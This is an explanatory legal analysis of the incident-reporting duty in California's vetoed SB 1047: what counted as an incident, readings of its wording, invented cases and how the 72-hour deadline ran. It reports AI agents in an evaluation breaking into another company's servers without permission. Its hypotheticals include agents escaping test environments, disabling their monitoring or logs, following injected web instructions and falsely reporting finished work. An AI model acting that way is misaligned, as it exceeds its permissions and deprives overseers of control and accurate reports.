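# The 72-hour AI safety incident reporting duty in California's SB 1047

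## SB 1047 and the place of incident reporting in it

California's Senate Bill 1047 would have required developers of the largest artificial intelligence models, the kind behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, to report safety incidents to the state Attorney General. The version the legislature passed (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 1047*, 2024) would have given a developer 72 hours to report after learning of an incident or learning enough to reasonably believe that one had occurred. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill a month after it passed, so no company ever filed a report under it, and any account of how the duty would have worked is an inference from the wording.

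### Why a state would want such reports

The company that trains a large model is usually the first to know when something goes wrong with it, and sometimes the only one. If someone steals a copy of the model, or the model misbehaves in an internal test, people outside the company may not notice. A state that wants to respond in time therefore depends on the developer to report the incident.

Besides helping the government respond to a particular failure, incident reports can inform later laws. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026), a study of the law California later enacted, describes a dilemma for lawmakers: acting too early may entrench policies that do not work, but waiting too long leaves the public exposed. Companies hold much of the technical expertise that would help lawmakers choose, and compulsory disclosure gives the government some of that knowledge.

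Developers may also have reasons not to disclose failures, since doing so can lead to investigations, lawsuits and product delays. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection addressed this point when it considered the bill in June 2024. Its analysis, *SB 1047* (2024), begins with an open letter that current and former OpenAI employees had released earlier that month. The signatories wrote that AI companies have "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight" and "weak obligations" to share what they know about the risks. The committee presented SB 1047 as a way to strengthen those obligations.

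The letter offers testimony about incentives from people who had worked in the industry, but it does not document a company hiding a particular incident. A closer test came in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that AI agents in an internal evaluation had reached the internet without permission and broken into the servers of another company, Hugging Face. According to the San Francisco news site Mission Local, the details came from OpenAI and from outside investigators it had given access. Those investigators could study only 18 days of activity, and they agreed not to examine how well OpenAI had investigated and repaired the failure. Reuters later linked OpenAI to a separate incident in May that the company had not made public.

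Voluntary disclosure produced a good deal of information in these cases, but not all of it, and no one outside the company controlled the schedule. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, although state officials said that California's reporting law did not require it to. But it also set the terms on which outsiders could look into it, and the May incident reached the public through a news agency.

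### Passage and veto

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced the bill in February 2024 as the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act. In his announcement, *Senator Wiener Introduces Legislation to Ensure Safe Development of Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence*, he presented it as basic precautions for a handful of very large developers, with no new obligations for startups. Three advocacy groups sponsored it: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in machine learning, endorsed it.

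The California Chamber of Commerce, the trade association TechNet and OpenAI's leadership were among the bill's opponents. Eight of California's members of Congress also wrote to Newsom, calling the concerns behind the bill "hypothetical", according to a Mission Local article published two years later.

The Senate passed an early version 32–1. After amendments over the summer, some of which changed the reporting clause, the Assembly passed the bill 48–16 on August 28. The Senate approved the amended text the next day, by 30–9 according to Tech Policy Press, or 29–9 according to Wiener's announcement, *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*.

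Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill did not consider whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. The message does not mention incident reporting, but its objection about size also applies to the reporting duty, since a developer whose model fell below the bill's thresholds would not have had to report the same failure to the state.

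Newsom did not dispute that the state should act before a catastrophe, and he promised to work with the legislature on another approach. In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Wiener objected that AI companies' voluntary commitments are unenforceable and seldom serve the public well, and that the veto left the companies with no binding rules from American policymakers.

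### The models and developers the bill covered

An AI model of this kind consists largely of numbers called weights, often billions of them. Training adjusts the weights until the model turns its inputs into useful outputs. Anyone with a copy of the weights and suitable hardware can run the model, which is why the bill listed theft and escape of the weights among the events that could count as a reportable incident.

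A model was a "covered model" if it was trained with more than 10^26 operations (single arithmetic steps, such as one multiplication) and that computing power cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices when training began. The developer would have estimated the cost itself, and the estimate had to be reasonable. The bill also covered models made by fine-tuning a covered model (training it further on additional data) if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million.

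Because both tests applied, the price of computing would have affected which models the bill covered. A training run of 10^26 operations costs $100 million when one dollar buys 10^18 operations. At half that price, the same run costs $50 million, and the resulting model would have fallen outside the bill, however capable it was. From 2027, the state's Government Operations Agency could have changed the numbers of operations but not the dollar figures, which would only have risen with inflation. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that if models at the threshold became cheap and also proved dangerous, the legislature might have to change the cost figure itself.

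The reporting duty was a preparation for future models and would have applied to hardly anyone when the committee wrote. The committee estimated that the most advanced models of mid-2024 had used about a tenth of the computing power specified in the bill's definition, and it described the bill's targets as models "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist".

The bill defined a "developer" as the person or company that carried out the initial training of a covered model, or fine-tuning large enough to create a new one. The definition excluded government bodies. It also seems to have excluded businesses that only built products on someone else's model. Such a business would have had no duty to tell the Attorney General about an incident, even if it was the first to see the model do something alarming, and the 72 hours would have begun only when the developer found out.

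Developers would have had to report on "covered model derivatives" as well, where they controlled them. The term took in four sorts of copy:

- an unmodified copy of a covered model;
- a copy with changes made after training that did not involve fine-tuning, such as new tools or the removal of safeguards;
- a copy with fine-tuning of no more than 3 × 10^25 operations;
- a copy combined with other software.

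Including derivatives mattered because companies seldom offer a model to the public exactly as it comes out of its first training run. Otherwise, a developer could have argued that an incident involved the product and not the covered model it was built on.

In the final text, the fine-tuning item applies only where the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. On a literal reading, a copy fine-tuned for $10 million or less was therefore neither a covered model nor, unless someone had combined it with other software, a derivative. The June version had no such cost condition. This was most likely a drafting error, in which a figure meant to separate large fine-tunes from small ones was applied to both. A court might well have interpreted the bill to close the gap, since the bill called for a liberal construction in keeping with its purposes, but a developer could have argued for the literal reading.

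### Critical harm

Every reportable incident had to increase the risk of a "critical harm", so this definition set the outer limit of the duty. The harm itself did not have to happen. The California Legislature listed four branches, each covering harm that a covered model or derivative causes or "materially enables":

- the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon in a way that results in mass casualties;
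- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, where a model carries out the attack or gives precise instructions for it;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a model that acts with limited human oversight, where the conduct would be a crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence if a human did it;
- other grave harms to public safety and security of comparable severity.

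The bill defined critical infrastructure as systems whose loss would have a debilitating effect on security, the economy, public health or safety in California. It did not define "mass casualties" or say what it meant to "materially enable" a harm. Developers would have had to interpret both terms themselves, and quickly, given the 72-hour deadline.

Three exclusions narrowed the definition of critical harm. Harm did not count if it came from information that an ordinary person could reasonably get elsewhere, so a model that repeated a public textbook would not have caused a critical harm. Harm also did not count if a covered model was part of a larger piece of software but did not materially contribute to that software's ability to cause the harm. The third exclusion removed harms that the developer's creation, storage, use or release of the model did not cause or materially enable.

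The exclusions would have carried over into reporting. If a user persuaded a model to explain how to make a poison, and the explanation was already in any good library, the developer could have concluded that the episode did not raise the risk of a critical harm and left it unreported. Whether that conclusion was right would often have depended on how much the model added to what the user could have found without it. This is a hard technical judgement, and the developer would have been the first to make it.

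### The bill's other duties

Reporting took up one sentence in a long list of obligations, which Inside Global Tech, a blog of the law firm Covington, sorts by when they applied. Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to protect it against intruders, build the ability to shut it down fully and promptly, and adopt a written safety and security protocol, with a redacted copy for the public. Before releasing the model or using it for anything beyond training and evaluation, the developer would have had to assess whether it could cause a critical harm, keep records of the tests and put safeguards in place. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, the bill forbade the use or release. Each year, the developer would also have had to review its procedures, undergo an outside audit (from 2026) and produce a statement of compliance signed by the chief technology officer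 or someone more senior. The reporting duty was the only one triggered by something going wrong rather than by a training run, a release or a yearly deadline.

The incident report was the bill's means of informing the state between scheduled audits and compliance statements. An auditor who came once a year might have learned of a theft of model weights many months afterwards, and a compliance statement would have described the risks the developer expected, which are not always the ones that materialise. The bill also protected employees who told the Attorney General that their company was breaking the rules, so a developer that did not report an incident would have run some risk that its own staff would.

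### What followed

Exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed a narrower bill by Wiener, SB 53, which the governor's office announced in *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025). SB 53 kept a reporting duty but applied it to a different set of events and set a standard deadline of 15 days. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act has a 72-hour deadline, as SB 1047 did, CIO Dive reported when Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025. Hochul signed the final version on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

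Illinois came third, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026, according to *Show Your Work* (2026) from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights. According to a summary by the Illinois Senate Democrats, the law also sets a 72-hour reporting deadline, shortened to 24 hours when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

In September 2026, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop recommendations on several AI safety measures, including expanded incident reporting (Moses, 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*).

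## What counted as an AI safety incident

A developer would have had to report an event only if it met a definition of about a hundred words. In section 22602(c) of the bill, the California Legislature defined an "artificial intelligence safety incident" as one that "demonstrably increases the risk of a critical harm" through one of four routes, introduced by the words "by means of":

- a covered model or derivative acting autonomously, other than at a user's request;
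- the theft, misappropriation, malicious use, accidental release or escape of the model's weights, or unauthorized access to them;
- a critical failure of technical or administrative controls, such as those that limit changes to the model;
- unauthorized use of the model to cause or materially enable a critical harm.

The event therefore had to raise the risk by at least one of the routes, though some events would have fitted several. A theft of weights would not have counted if the thieves could do nothing dangerous with them. A scientific paper that made a chemical weapon easier to build would have raised the risk, but not by any of the routes.

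The legislature did not define the word "incident" itself. Later lawmakers have not defined it either, according to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026), which covers the laws of California and New York, among others.

### Two readings of "by means of"

In the bill's definition of an AI safety incident, the words "by means of" can attach to the harm or to the incident. Inside Global Tech, a blog by Covington lawyers, attached them to the harm, so that an incident is anything that makes a critical harm more likely to come about through one of the listed events, such as autonomous behavior or stolen weights. *Guide to SB 1047*, by the blogger thezvi, attached them to the incident, so that one of the listed events must already have happened.

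The choice between the two readings makes no difference for most events, but it matters for early warnings. Suppose a hacker steals the passwords that protect a developer's weights but has not yet used them. On Covington's reading, the developer might have had to report the theft at once, because it made a catastrophe involving stolen weights more likely. On the other reading, because nobody has touched the weights, the developer would have had to report only if losing the passwords was itself a critical failure of controls.

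The grammar slightly favors Covington's reading, since "by means of" directly follows "a critical harm occurring". That reading also makes better sense of the route about unauthorized use. Under the other reading, someone must already have used the model to cause a critical harm, so it is odd to speak of an increased risk of one. But the other reading fits unauthorized access better, because an event at a company, such as access to a file, is not naturally a "means" by which people die. It also fits the developer's duty to report incidents "affecting" its model. In an early version of the RAISE Act, the New York State Senate borrowed the list of routes and removed the doubt by referring to an incident "of the following kinds".

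The definition does not require that the developer failed to take reasonable care, although the guide by thezvi also describes an incident as the result of such a failure. A developer that had guarded its weights as well as anyone could, and lost them to a foreign intelligence service, would still have had to report the theft.

### An increase compared with what

The risk test implies a comparison with a baseline that the legislature did not specify. The most natural baseline is what the risk would have been without the incident. On that reading, a theft of weights counts because the thief can now do something they could not do before.

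Earlier drafts instead counted only harms that would be significantly harder to cause without a covered model. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection objected that this might exempt an autonomous robot that went on a stabbing spree, since its maker could just as easily have used a knife. The legislature dropped the wording but kept part of the idea in the exclusions from critical harm. *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, an unsigned guide to the August text, describes the definition as limited to "marginal risks" and predicts that judges would often ask whether a malicious actor could have caused the harm anyway.

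A developer could have used that question to argue against reporting. If a thief could have downloaded an equally capable model for free, the developer might say, the theft of its own model added nothing to the danger. The argument has some force, but the bill limited it when the danger came from information, because the exclusion for public information did not count other covered models as public sources. A developer could therefore have pointed to a textbook, or to a model too small for the bill to cover, but not to a competitor's covered model that gave out the same information.

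The definition is harder to apply to discoveries. When testers find that a model has always been able to help design a dangerous virus, the developer learns about the risk but the risk itself has not changed, so the definition, read literally, did not cover the finding. The New York State Senate text would have dealt with it more easily because it required an incident to provide "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk", and an event can provide evidence of a danger without adding to it. In *RTFB*, a later post on the New York bill, thezvi paraphrased that test as something going wrong in a way that makes the developer more worried, but worry alone would not have been enough under SB 1047.

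The bill also set no minimum size for the increase. Its definition didn't exclude a theft that raised the chance of a catastrophe in the coming year from one in 100,000 to two in 100,000. An earlier version limited the autonomy route to behavior that "materially increases" a risk, but the final text dropped that phrase. A developer could still have argued that nobody can demonstrate so small a change, since there is no record of AI catastrophes from which to calculate one. Although "demonstrably" concerns proof, in practice it would probably also have excluded increases too small to detect.

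### Demonstrable to whom

The bill did not say who had to be convinced that the risk had increased. The developer would have decided first, the Attorney General could have disagreed later, and a court would have decided if there was a lawsuit. "Demonstrably" most likely meant that the available evidence could show the increase in risk to a reasonable outsider, not that anyone had already shown it. A developer would have had to report once it had grounds for a reasonable belief that an incident had occurred, which would make little sense if the definition required the increase to have been proven already.

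Some of the evidence would have come from the tests that the bill required before a model's release. A later theft of the model would have been easy to classify as an incident if those tests had shown that it gave real help with a nerve agent, but without such a result the developer could reasonably have argued that the theft did not raise the risk.

That argument would not always have succeeded. A thief can strip out a model's safeguards or train it further, and the bill required developers to plan their testing with such changes in mind. A clean result for the model as sold therefore would not have shown what it could do after a thief modified it. A developer that lost a model during development might also have had no results to consult. And a developer that tested carelessly would have had less evidence against it than one that tested well, which would have given developers an incentive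 to test less carefully.

The broad definition of "critical harm" made the judgement harder. Anthropic (2024), the company that develops Claude, asked the legislature in a July letter to remove what it called a "vague catch-all" from the definition. The catch-all, which covered other grave harms of comparable severity, stayed in the bill. A developer that had ruled out weapons, attacks on infrastructure and crimes by an unsupervised model would still have had to consider whether the incident raised the risk of another comparably grave harm.

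### Near misses

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) divides incidents into those that caused real-world harm and near misses, which could have caused harm but did not. Near misses could have qualified under SB 1047 because the bill required only an increase in risk, not actual harm.

An incident that raised the risk only temporarily probably still counted as one that "increases" it. Suppose an agent (a model that can carry out tasks with software tools) begins an attack on a city's water system and an engineer stops it halfway. The danger has passed, and the city may even be safer than before, because the developer now knows about the fault. If temporary increases didn't count, a developer could have avoided the duty by containing the problem quickly, and the Attorney General would have heard only about incidents that nobody had managed to contain.

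According to *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025), other security-critical sectors define incidents by clear criteria and include events that did no harm. The paper cites the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, whose definition includes some malfunctions that hurt no one. SB 1047 also included near misses, but its criteria were much less clear. An AI developer would have had to judge whether an event had changed the likelihood of a disaster that has never happened, while an aircraft operator can usually see whether a system has malfunctioned.

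### Autonomous behavior

The autonomy route covered a model that behaves autonomously "other than at the request of a user". Obvious examples are a model that, without being told to, tries to copy itself to another machine, switches off the software that monitors it, or attacks another computer.

Taken alone, these words would also cover an agent that tidies a folder without being asked. They do not include "unsafe" or any similar term. An earlier version did, and the California Chamber of Commerce complained that the bill did not define the term, as CalChamber (2024) reported that April. Under the risk test in the final text, unrequested behavior counted only if it demonstrably made a critical harm more likely, a stricter condition than being unsafe in the everyday sense. An agent that deleted a customer's database, or falsely reported that it had finished a job, could cost someone a great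 deal of money without coming close to causing a critical harm.

This route did not cover harm that a user requested. If someone told a model to attack a hospital's computers and it obeyed, the developer would have had to look to the route on unauthorized use.

The word "request" would have caused the most trouble, because people usually give an agent a goal and let it choose the means. Suppose a user asks an agent to speed up a calculation, and the agent breaks into another company's servers to get more computing power. The developer could have said that the agent was doing what the user requested. The better reading is that a request covers what the user asked for or would have expected, not every step the agent might take. On the developer's reading, this route would hardly ever have applied, because nearly every agent has an assigned task. The bill's list of critical harms also included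 crimes by models acting with limited human oversight, which suggests that the legislature had such agents in mind.

The bill did not define "user" either. An employee running a test is a user in the ordinary sense of the word. An attempt by the model to break out of its test environment is requested behavior if the employee told it to try, but not if the employee only gave it a puzzle and it tried to break out to look for the answer.

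The word "autonomously" raises a different problem when an outsider manipulates the model. For example, an agent may follow instructions that a stranger has hidden in a web page. The user did not request the resulting behavior, but a person did direct it, so a developer could have denied that the model acted autonomously. The developer might still have had to report the episode as a failure of controls.

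### The weights

The route on model weights is the most concrete of the four. It covers an intruder who copies the weights, an employee who takes them to a new job, a business partner who keeps them after a contract ends, and an engineer who uploads them to a public website by mistake. The word "escape" seems to cover a model that sends its own weights out of the developer's systems.

All six terms in this route apply to the model's weights, not to the model in general. When an agent leaves its test environment and reaches the internet, the weights normally stay on the developer's machines while the agent sends commands from there. In ordinary speech the model has escaped, but its weights have not, so the developer would have had to consider the routes on autonomy or controls. A person who uses a stolen account to chat with a model has not gained access to its weights either. Theft of a developer's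 training methods or customer records also would not have counted under this route, even if the methods would have helped a rival build an equally dangerous model.

Deliberately publishing a model's weights for anyone to download, as some developers do, would not have counted as an incident either, because the list covered only "inadvertent" release. The bill's separate ban on unreasonably risky releases applied to the decision to publish.

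"Malicious use" of weights is less clear, but it probably refers to someone who holds the weights and runs or alters them for a harmful purpose. The phrase could also cover every malicious prompt typed into a chatbot, since anyone who runs a model uses its weights. But that reading would have left little for the separate item on unauthorized use to cover, and courts generally avoid reading one item in a list so broadly that it makes another redundant.

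The term "covered model" probably included models still in training, though its definition leaves some doubt. The bill defined a covered model as one "trained using" more than 10^26 operations, and a model halfway through its training may not yet have used that many. On a literal reading, a thief who took the half-finished weights of such a model would not have taken those of a covered model. But the bill's shutdown rules referred to "the training of a covered model", and the bill required protection against intruders before training began. Those provisions would be hard to explain if the term applied only to finished models.

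Under SB 1047, theft of model weights or unauthorized access to them could count as a safety incident even if no one was injured as a result. SB 53 counts unauthorized access to weights only if it results in death or bodily injury, according to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*.

### Failed controls

Technical controls include filters that block dangerous answers, permissions that restrict who can open a file, and software that monitors what an agent does. Administrative controls are rules for people, such as a requirement that two managers approve any change to a model's safeguards. The bill required some controls of each kind, including protection against intruders, a means of shutting the model down, and senior staff responsible for the safety protocol. A serious failure of any of these would have been the clearest example of an incident under this route.

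The definition's only example concerns controls on modifying the model. Many developers let customers fine-tune a model through an online service, with checks to stop them from removing its safeguards. If the checks failed, customers could make a safe model dangerous without having a copy of its weights.

"Critical" is the unclear word here. It could describe the control, so that a brief lapse in an essential safeguard would count, or the failure, so that only a complete breakdown would. It could also echo "critical harm" and add nothing to the risk test. A developer would have preferred the second meaning, but a combination of the first two fits the bill's purpose better. Under that reading, a failure would have to be serious enough to stop an important protection from working.

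Users get around chatbot safeguards all the time, so developers would constantly have had to decide whether this counted as an incident. Whether each success is a "failure" of controls is debatable, since no developer expects its filters to stop every attempt. But the risk test would have excluded most cases, because an incident had to raise the risk of a critical harm. Getting a model to swear or repeat textbook chemistry does not raise that risk, though a method that reliably draws out detailed biological weapons guidance, which an ordinary person could not get elsewhere, might well do so.

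The control-failure route seems to leave out controls that worked as designed but were badly designed. If a developer's rules let any contractor download the weights, and a contractor does so, no control has failed in the usual sense, because the developer had none to prevent it. The developer might have breached its duty to protect the model, but it would not clearly have a control failure to report until somebody misused the access.

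### Unauthorized use

The last route covered "unauthorized use" of a model or derivative to cause or materially enable a critical harm. The standard example is a terrorist group that uses a chatbot to plan a nerve agent attack. Even with a valid paid account, the group's use would be unauthorized if the developer's terms forbade help with weapons, as they probably would.

The bill did not specify whose authorization counted. The developer is the obvious candidate, but a business that builds its own product on the model also sets terms for its customers. If the two sets of terms conflict, the developer's should probably prevail, because the developer had the duty to report.

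"To cause" could refer to purpose or result. If it meant result, this route would have applied only after mass casualties or huge damage had occurred, making the words about increasing a risk redundant. Purpose is the better reading, so a serious attempt would have been enough. A hopeless attempt, such as asking for a bomb recipe and being refused, would not have counted because it did not raise the risk.

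In thezvi's reading, to "materially enable" harm means to make a significant contribution without which the outcome would probably have been different. On that reading, a model that corrected the spelling in an attacker's plans would not have materially enabled the attack. But a developer that spotted a suspicious user would often have had to decide whether to report before it knew how much the model had helped.

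The definition may not have covered disasters caused by authorized use. Suppose a power company uses a model as its contract allows, and the model gives bad instructions that black out a state. The developer might have had to report a failure of controls, if a control had failed, or autonomous behavior, if the model had acted without a request. If neither applied, the definition did not obviously cover the blackout, even though the harm had already happened. New York's legislature closed this gap in the version of the RAISE Act it passed in 2025, which, as quoted by thezvi, counts any "known incidence of critical harm" as a safety incident in its own right.

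### Copies the developer did not control

Under section 22603(g), a developer had to report an AI safety incident only if the incident affected the covered model or a covered model derivative "controlled by the developer". The definition of an incident covered all derivatives, whoever held them, so an incident could meet the definition without anyone having to report it.

The reporting duty covered incidents affecting derivatives only if the developer controlled them, but on its face the bill set no such condition for the covered model itself. This difference is smaller than it looks, because an unmodified copy of a covered model also counted as a derivative. Once someone else controlled a copy, the developer would normally have had to report only incidents affecting its own.

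The effect is clearest with openly released weights. Suppose a developer publishes its weights, and a stranger downloads them, removes the safeguards and uses the modified model to plan a cyberattack on a power grid. The attack plan may well be an AI safety incident, but it involves a copy that the developer cannot switch off or inspect. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* states, in discussing the shutdown requirement, that copies of released weights held by others are not controlled by the developer. The reporting duty used the same phrase, so it very likely had the same limit. This would have met much of CalChamber's objection to an earlier version, that developers of open models would have to monitor every use of them.

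The stranger would have had no duty to report either, unless they had fine-tuned the model enough to become the developer of a new covered model. Who should report in such cases is still an open question. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* suggests that the company hosting an open model might report, but leaves the matter to future research.

One reasonable argument for a wider duty is that all unmodified copies of a model contain the same numbers, so a fault found in a downloaded copy is usually in the developer's copy too. If a researcher showed that a simple trick made the public copy explain how to build a biological weapon, and the trick also worked on the developer's commercial service, the problem would affect a copy the developer did control. The developer would then have had to apply the rest of the definition to its own service. The argument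 would be much weaker if the developer no longer ran the model anywhere.

The bill did not define "controlled". Earlier drafts of the shutdown rule had referred to computers within a developer's "custody, control, or possession", including those it rented. The shorter wording left some commercial arrangements in doubt. A developer surely controls a model it runs on rented machines. If a cloud company ran the model on its own machines and sold access under its own name, the developer's control would have depended on the contract, and above all on whether the developer could change the model or shut it off.

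If someone stole model weights in a developer's keeping, the developer would have had to report the theft to the state. The stolen copy would then have been a derivative outside the developer's control, so the bill would not clearly have required the developer to report the thief's later use of it.

### Four invented cases

*Stolen weights.* An intruder copies the complete weights of a covered model. The developer's own tests have shown that, without its safeguards, the model gives experts substantial help in making a dangerous virus. On the better reading, the developer had to report this. The theft fits the weights route exactly, it affected the developer's own copy, and the intruder can now run the model without filters or monitoring. The developer might answer that the intruder could be a competitor who only wants to study the model and poses little danger to the public, so nobody can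 demonstrate that the risk has risen. But the definition did not require the developer to know who the intruder was or what they intended. Losing control of a dangerous model to an unknown person raises the risk even if most thieves would do nothing terrible with it. The developer would have a considerably stronger case if the intruder had taken only an encrypted copy without the key, or if careful tests had found no dangerous ability in the model even after modification.

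An engineer opens the folder that holds the model weights without permission and leaves after ten minutes. Reliable logs show that the engineer copied nothing. This is plainly unauthorized access, but the better reading is that it was not reportable. The engineer left with nothing that could help anyone cause a critical harm, and it would be hard to show that the risk had risen even during the ten minutes. The counterargument is that the engineer could have copied the weights, and that if a temporary rise in risk is enough when an engineer halts an attack on a water system, it should be enough here. But in the water case a harmful act was under way, whereas here there was only an opportunity for one. That distinction is reasonable, but it is not in the bill's text, and it depends heavily on the logs. If they had gaps, or if the same weakness had let other people in, the developer would have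 had much more reason to report.

Suppose testers discover that a filter meant to block help with biological weapons stops working when they write in a rare language. The developer has not yet released the model, and no outsider can use it. The better reading is that no report was due. The filter may have failed critically, but the public was never exposed to the failure, and discovering it makes a later disaster less likely. A lawyer could object that the legislature expressly excluded training and evaluation from several neighboring provisions, such as the ban on using a model that posed an unreasonable risk, but not from incident reporting. That is a good argument that incidents during testing could count, but it does not establish that this one raised the risk.

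The answer changes if the same filter already protects a service with millions of users. Anyone who knows the language could have obtained the dangerous help, and the developer should have reported the failure. The developer's best objection would be that, if the filter had never worked in that language, the risk had not increased between release and discovery. But it would be strange to require developers to report a safeguard that breaks and not one that never worked. It would have been more sensible for a court to compare the risk with what it would have been if the filter had worked. Still, the objection follows the ordinary meaning of "increases" quite closely, and a court would have had to consider it seriously.

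A user asks an agent to correct an error in a spreadsheet. The agent corrects it, but also renames several files and posts a note on the company's message board. Nobody requested either action, so the behavior fits the autonomy route, read literally. But it has no visible connection with mass casualties or $500 million in damage, so the developer would not have had to report it. One could argue that an agent that exceeds its instructions in an office might also do so at a chemical plant, which would make the behavior a sign of danger. Perhaps it is, but an incident had to increase the risk of a critical harm, and a sign of an existing danger does not increase that risk. The argument would be stronger if the agent had switched off its own activity log instead of posting the note. That would not have hurt anyone either, but it would have made the developer less able to notice and stop whatever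 the agent did next.

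## The 72-hour deadline, the report and the penalties

Under section 22603(g) of the bill, a developer would have had 72 hours to report an AI safety incident to the Attorney General. The 72 hours could run from when the developer learned of the incident or from when it learned "facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one had occurred.

The legislature joined the triggers with "or" and did not specify which one governed if they fell at different times. The better reading is that the 72 hours began at whichever came first. A developer could have argued that it only had to satisfy one of them and so could wait until it was certain. That reading would have made the reasonable belief trigger redundant, because a developer that knows about an incident almost always had good grounds for believing in it at the same moment or earlier.

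Summaries of the bill tend to simplify the reasonable belief trigger. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* omits it, and Inside Global Tech describes it as the developer "developing a reasonable belief". The bill was slightly stricter, because the trigger depended on the facts the developer had learned, not on what its staff concluded from them. If a security team had strong evidence of a theft but persuaded itself of an innocent explanation, the 72 hours would probably still have started.

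The period still began only when someone had learned the facts, not when a careful developer would have found out. If a company's logs recorded a theft and nobody read them, the company would not have been late with its report, though it might have breached its separate duty to protect the model against intruders.

The belief also had to concern an AI safety incident, which by definition raised the risk of a critical harm. A developer often has evidence that someone copied a file before it has evidence that the file is dangerous. A developer that lost the weights of an untested model might have claimed that the 72 hours started only when tests showed what the model could do, perhaps weeks later. The Attorney General could have answered that losing a model of this size to an unknown intruder was already good reason to believe the risk had risen.

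### From the first alert to the report

Suppose again that an intruder copies the weights of a covered model. The developer already knows from its tests that the model is dangerous without its safeguards, so it only has to find out whether a theft took place, which it does in stages.

| Time | Hours since the alert | Event |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, 2 a.m. | 0 | Monitoring software records a large transfer from the server that holds the weights. No one is watching. |
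| Monday, 9 a.m. | 7 | An engineer reads the alert and takes the transfer for a routine backup. |
| Monday, 3 p.m. | 13 | The engineer finds that there was no backup, that the data went to an unknown address and that the login belongs to an employee on leave. |
| Tuesday, 11 a.m. | 33 | The head of security tells the company's executives and lawyers. |
| Thursday, 3 p.m. | 85 | 72 hours have passed since the engineer's discovery. |
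| Friday, 5 p.m. | 111 | Outside investigators confirm that the intruder took a complete, usable copy of the weights. |
| The next Monday, 5 p.m. | 183 | 72 hours have passed since the confirmation. |

The report would most likely have been due at 3 p.m. on Thursday. At 9 a.m. on Monday the engineer had only one odd alert with an ordinary explanation, which was weak evidence of a theft. By 3 p.m. that explanation had failed and the other facts pointed to an intruder. The developer would therefore have had to tell the Attorney General about a theft it believed had happened but could not yet prove, while investigators were still at work.

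If only confirmed knowledge had started the 72-hour period, the deadline would have been 5 p.m. on the following Monday, 98 hours later. The investigators needed those 98 hours to turn a reasonable belief into certainty. Under such a rule, a slower investigation would have given the developer a later deadline, and an investigation that never reached a firm conclusion would have left it with no deadline.

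The bill set the deadline in hours and made no exception for weekends. A developer might have tried to use California's general rule that moves a legal deadline from a weekend or holiday to the next working day, but it isn't clear that the rule applies to a period measured in hours.

### Whose knowledge counted

Most developers under SB 1047 would have been companies, which learn things only through people, but the bill did not specify whose knowledge counted. In the example, the engineer had the important facts on Monday afternoon, but the executives heard about them at a meeting 20 hours later. If the 72 hours had run from that meeting, the report would have been due at 11 a.m. on Friday.

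Under a general rule in California's Civil Code, a company has notice of what its agents know and ought, in good faith and with ordinary care, to pass on to it. An engineer responsible for the security of the weights plainly ought to pass on signs of a theft, so the engineer's knowledge would likely have counted as the company's. The rule would probably not have covered a salesperson who overheard a rumor about the theft at a conference and thought nothing of it.

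A developer could have replied that the bill required it to put senior staff in charge of compliance, so the 72 hours should run from when those staff learned of the incident. This argument is weak because the reporting clause refers to the developer, not to its senior staff, and because the later start would have rewarded companies that were slow to tell senior staff about incidents.

It is harder to say whether the 72 hours would have started if several employees had each known part of the story. One might have known that there was no backup, and another that the owner of the login was on leave, without either having reason to suspect a theft. A court might have combined their knowledge and found that the company had learned enough, or it might have refused because nobody in the company was in a position to form the belief that a theft had occurred. The 2 a.m. alert probably would not have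 counted until a person read it, because until then no one had learned of the transfer, even though software had recorded it.

Contractors raise a similar problem. If a cloud company had noticed the intruder first, the developer's 72 hours would probably have started only when the developer was told, unless the cloud company was acting as its agent for security. SB 1047 did not require the cloud company to report the intrusion to the developer. The European Union's privacy law, by contrast, requires a firm that handles personal data for someone else to tell that client of a breach without undue delay.

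### Older 72-hour rules

Seventy-two hours was already a familiar deadline in laws on computer security, but the older rules start the period at different points.

Article 33 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), as adopted in 2016, requires an organisation to notify its regulator of a personal data breach within 72 hours of having "become aware" of it, where feasible. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's privacy regulators, says in its *Guidelines 9/2022 on personal data breach notification under GDPR* (2023) that an organisation is aware when it has a "reasonable degree of certainty" that a security incident has compromised personal data. The board allows a short investigation first. In one of its examples, a customer phones a bank to report receiving someone else's monthly statement, and the bank takes up to 24 hours to establish what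 happened.

Reasonable certainty seems to require slightly more than reasonable belief. Under the GDPR's test, the developer in the example might have had until Tuesday to check the engineer's findings before the 72 hours began. In other respects the GDPR is stricter. An organisation must report a breach unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk, whereas under SB 1047 an event counted as an incident only if it raised the risk of a critical harm. An organisation also can't usually postpone a GDPR report until it has finished assessing the danger, according to an article on the legal site JD Supra about another set of the board's guidelines.

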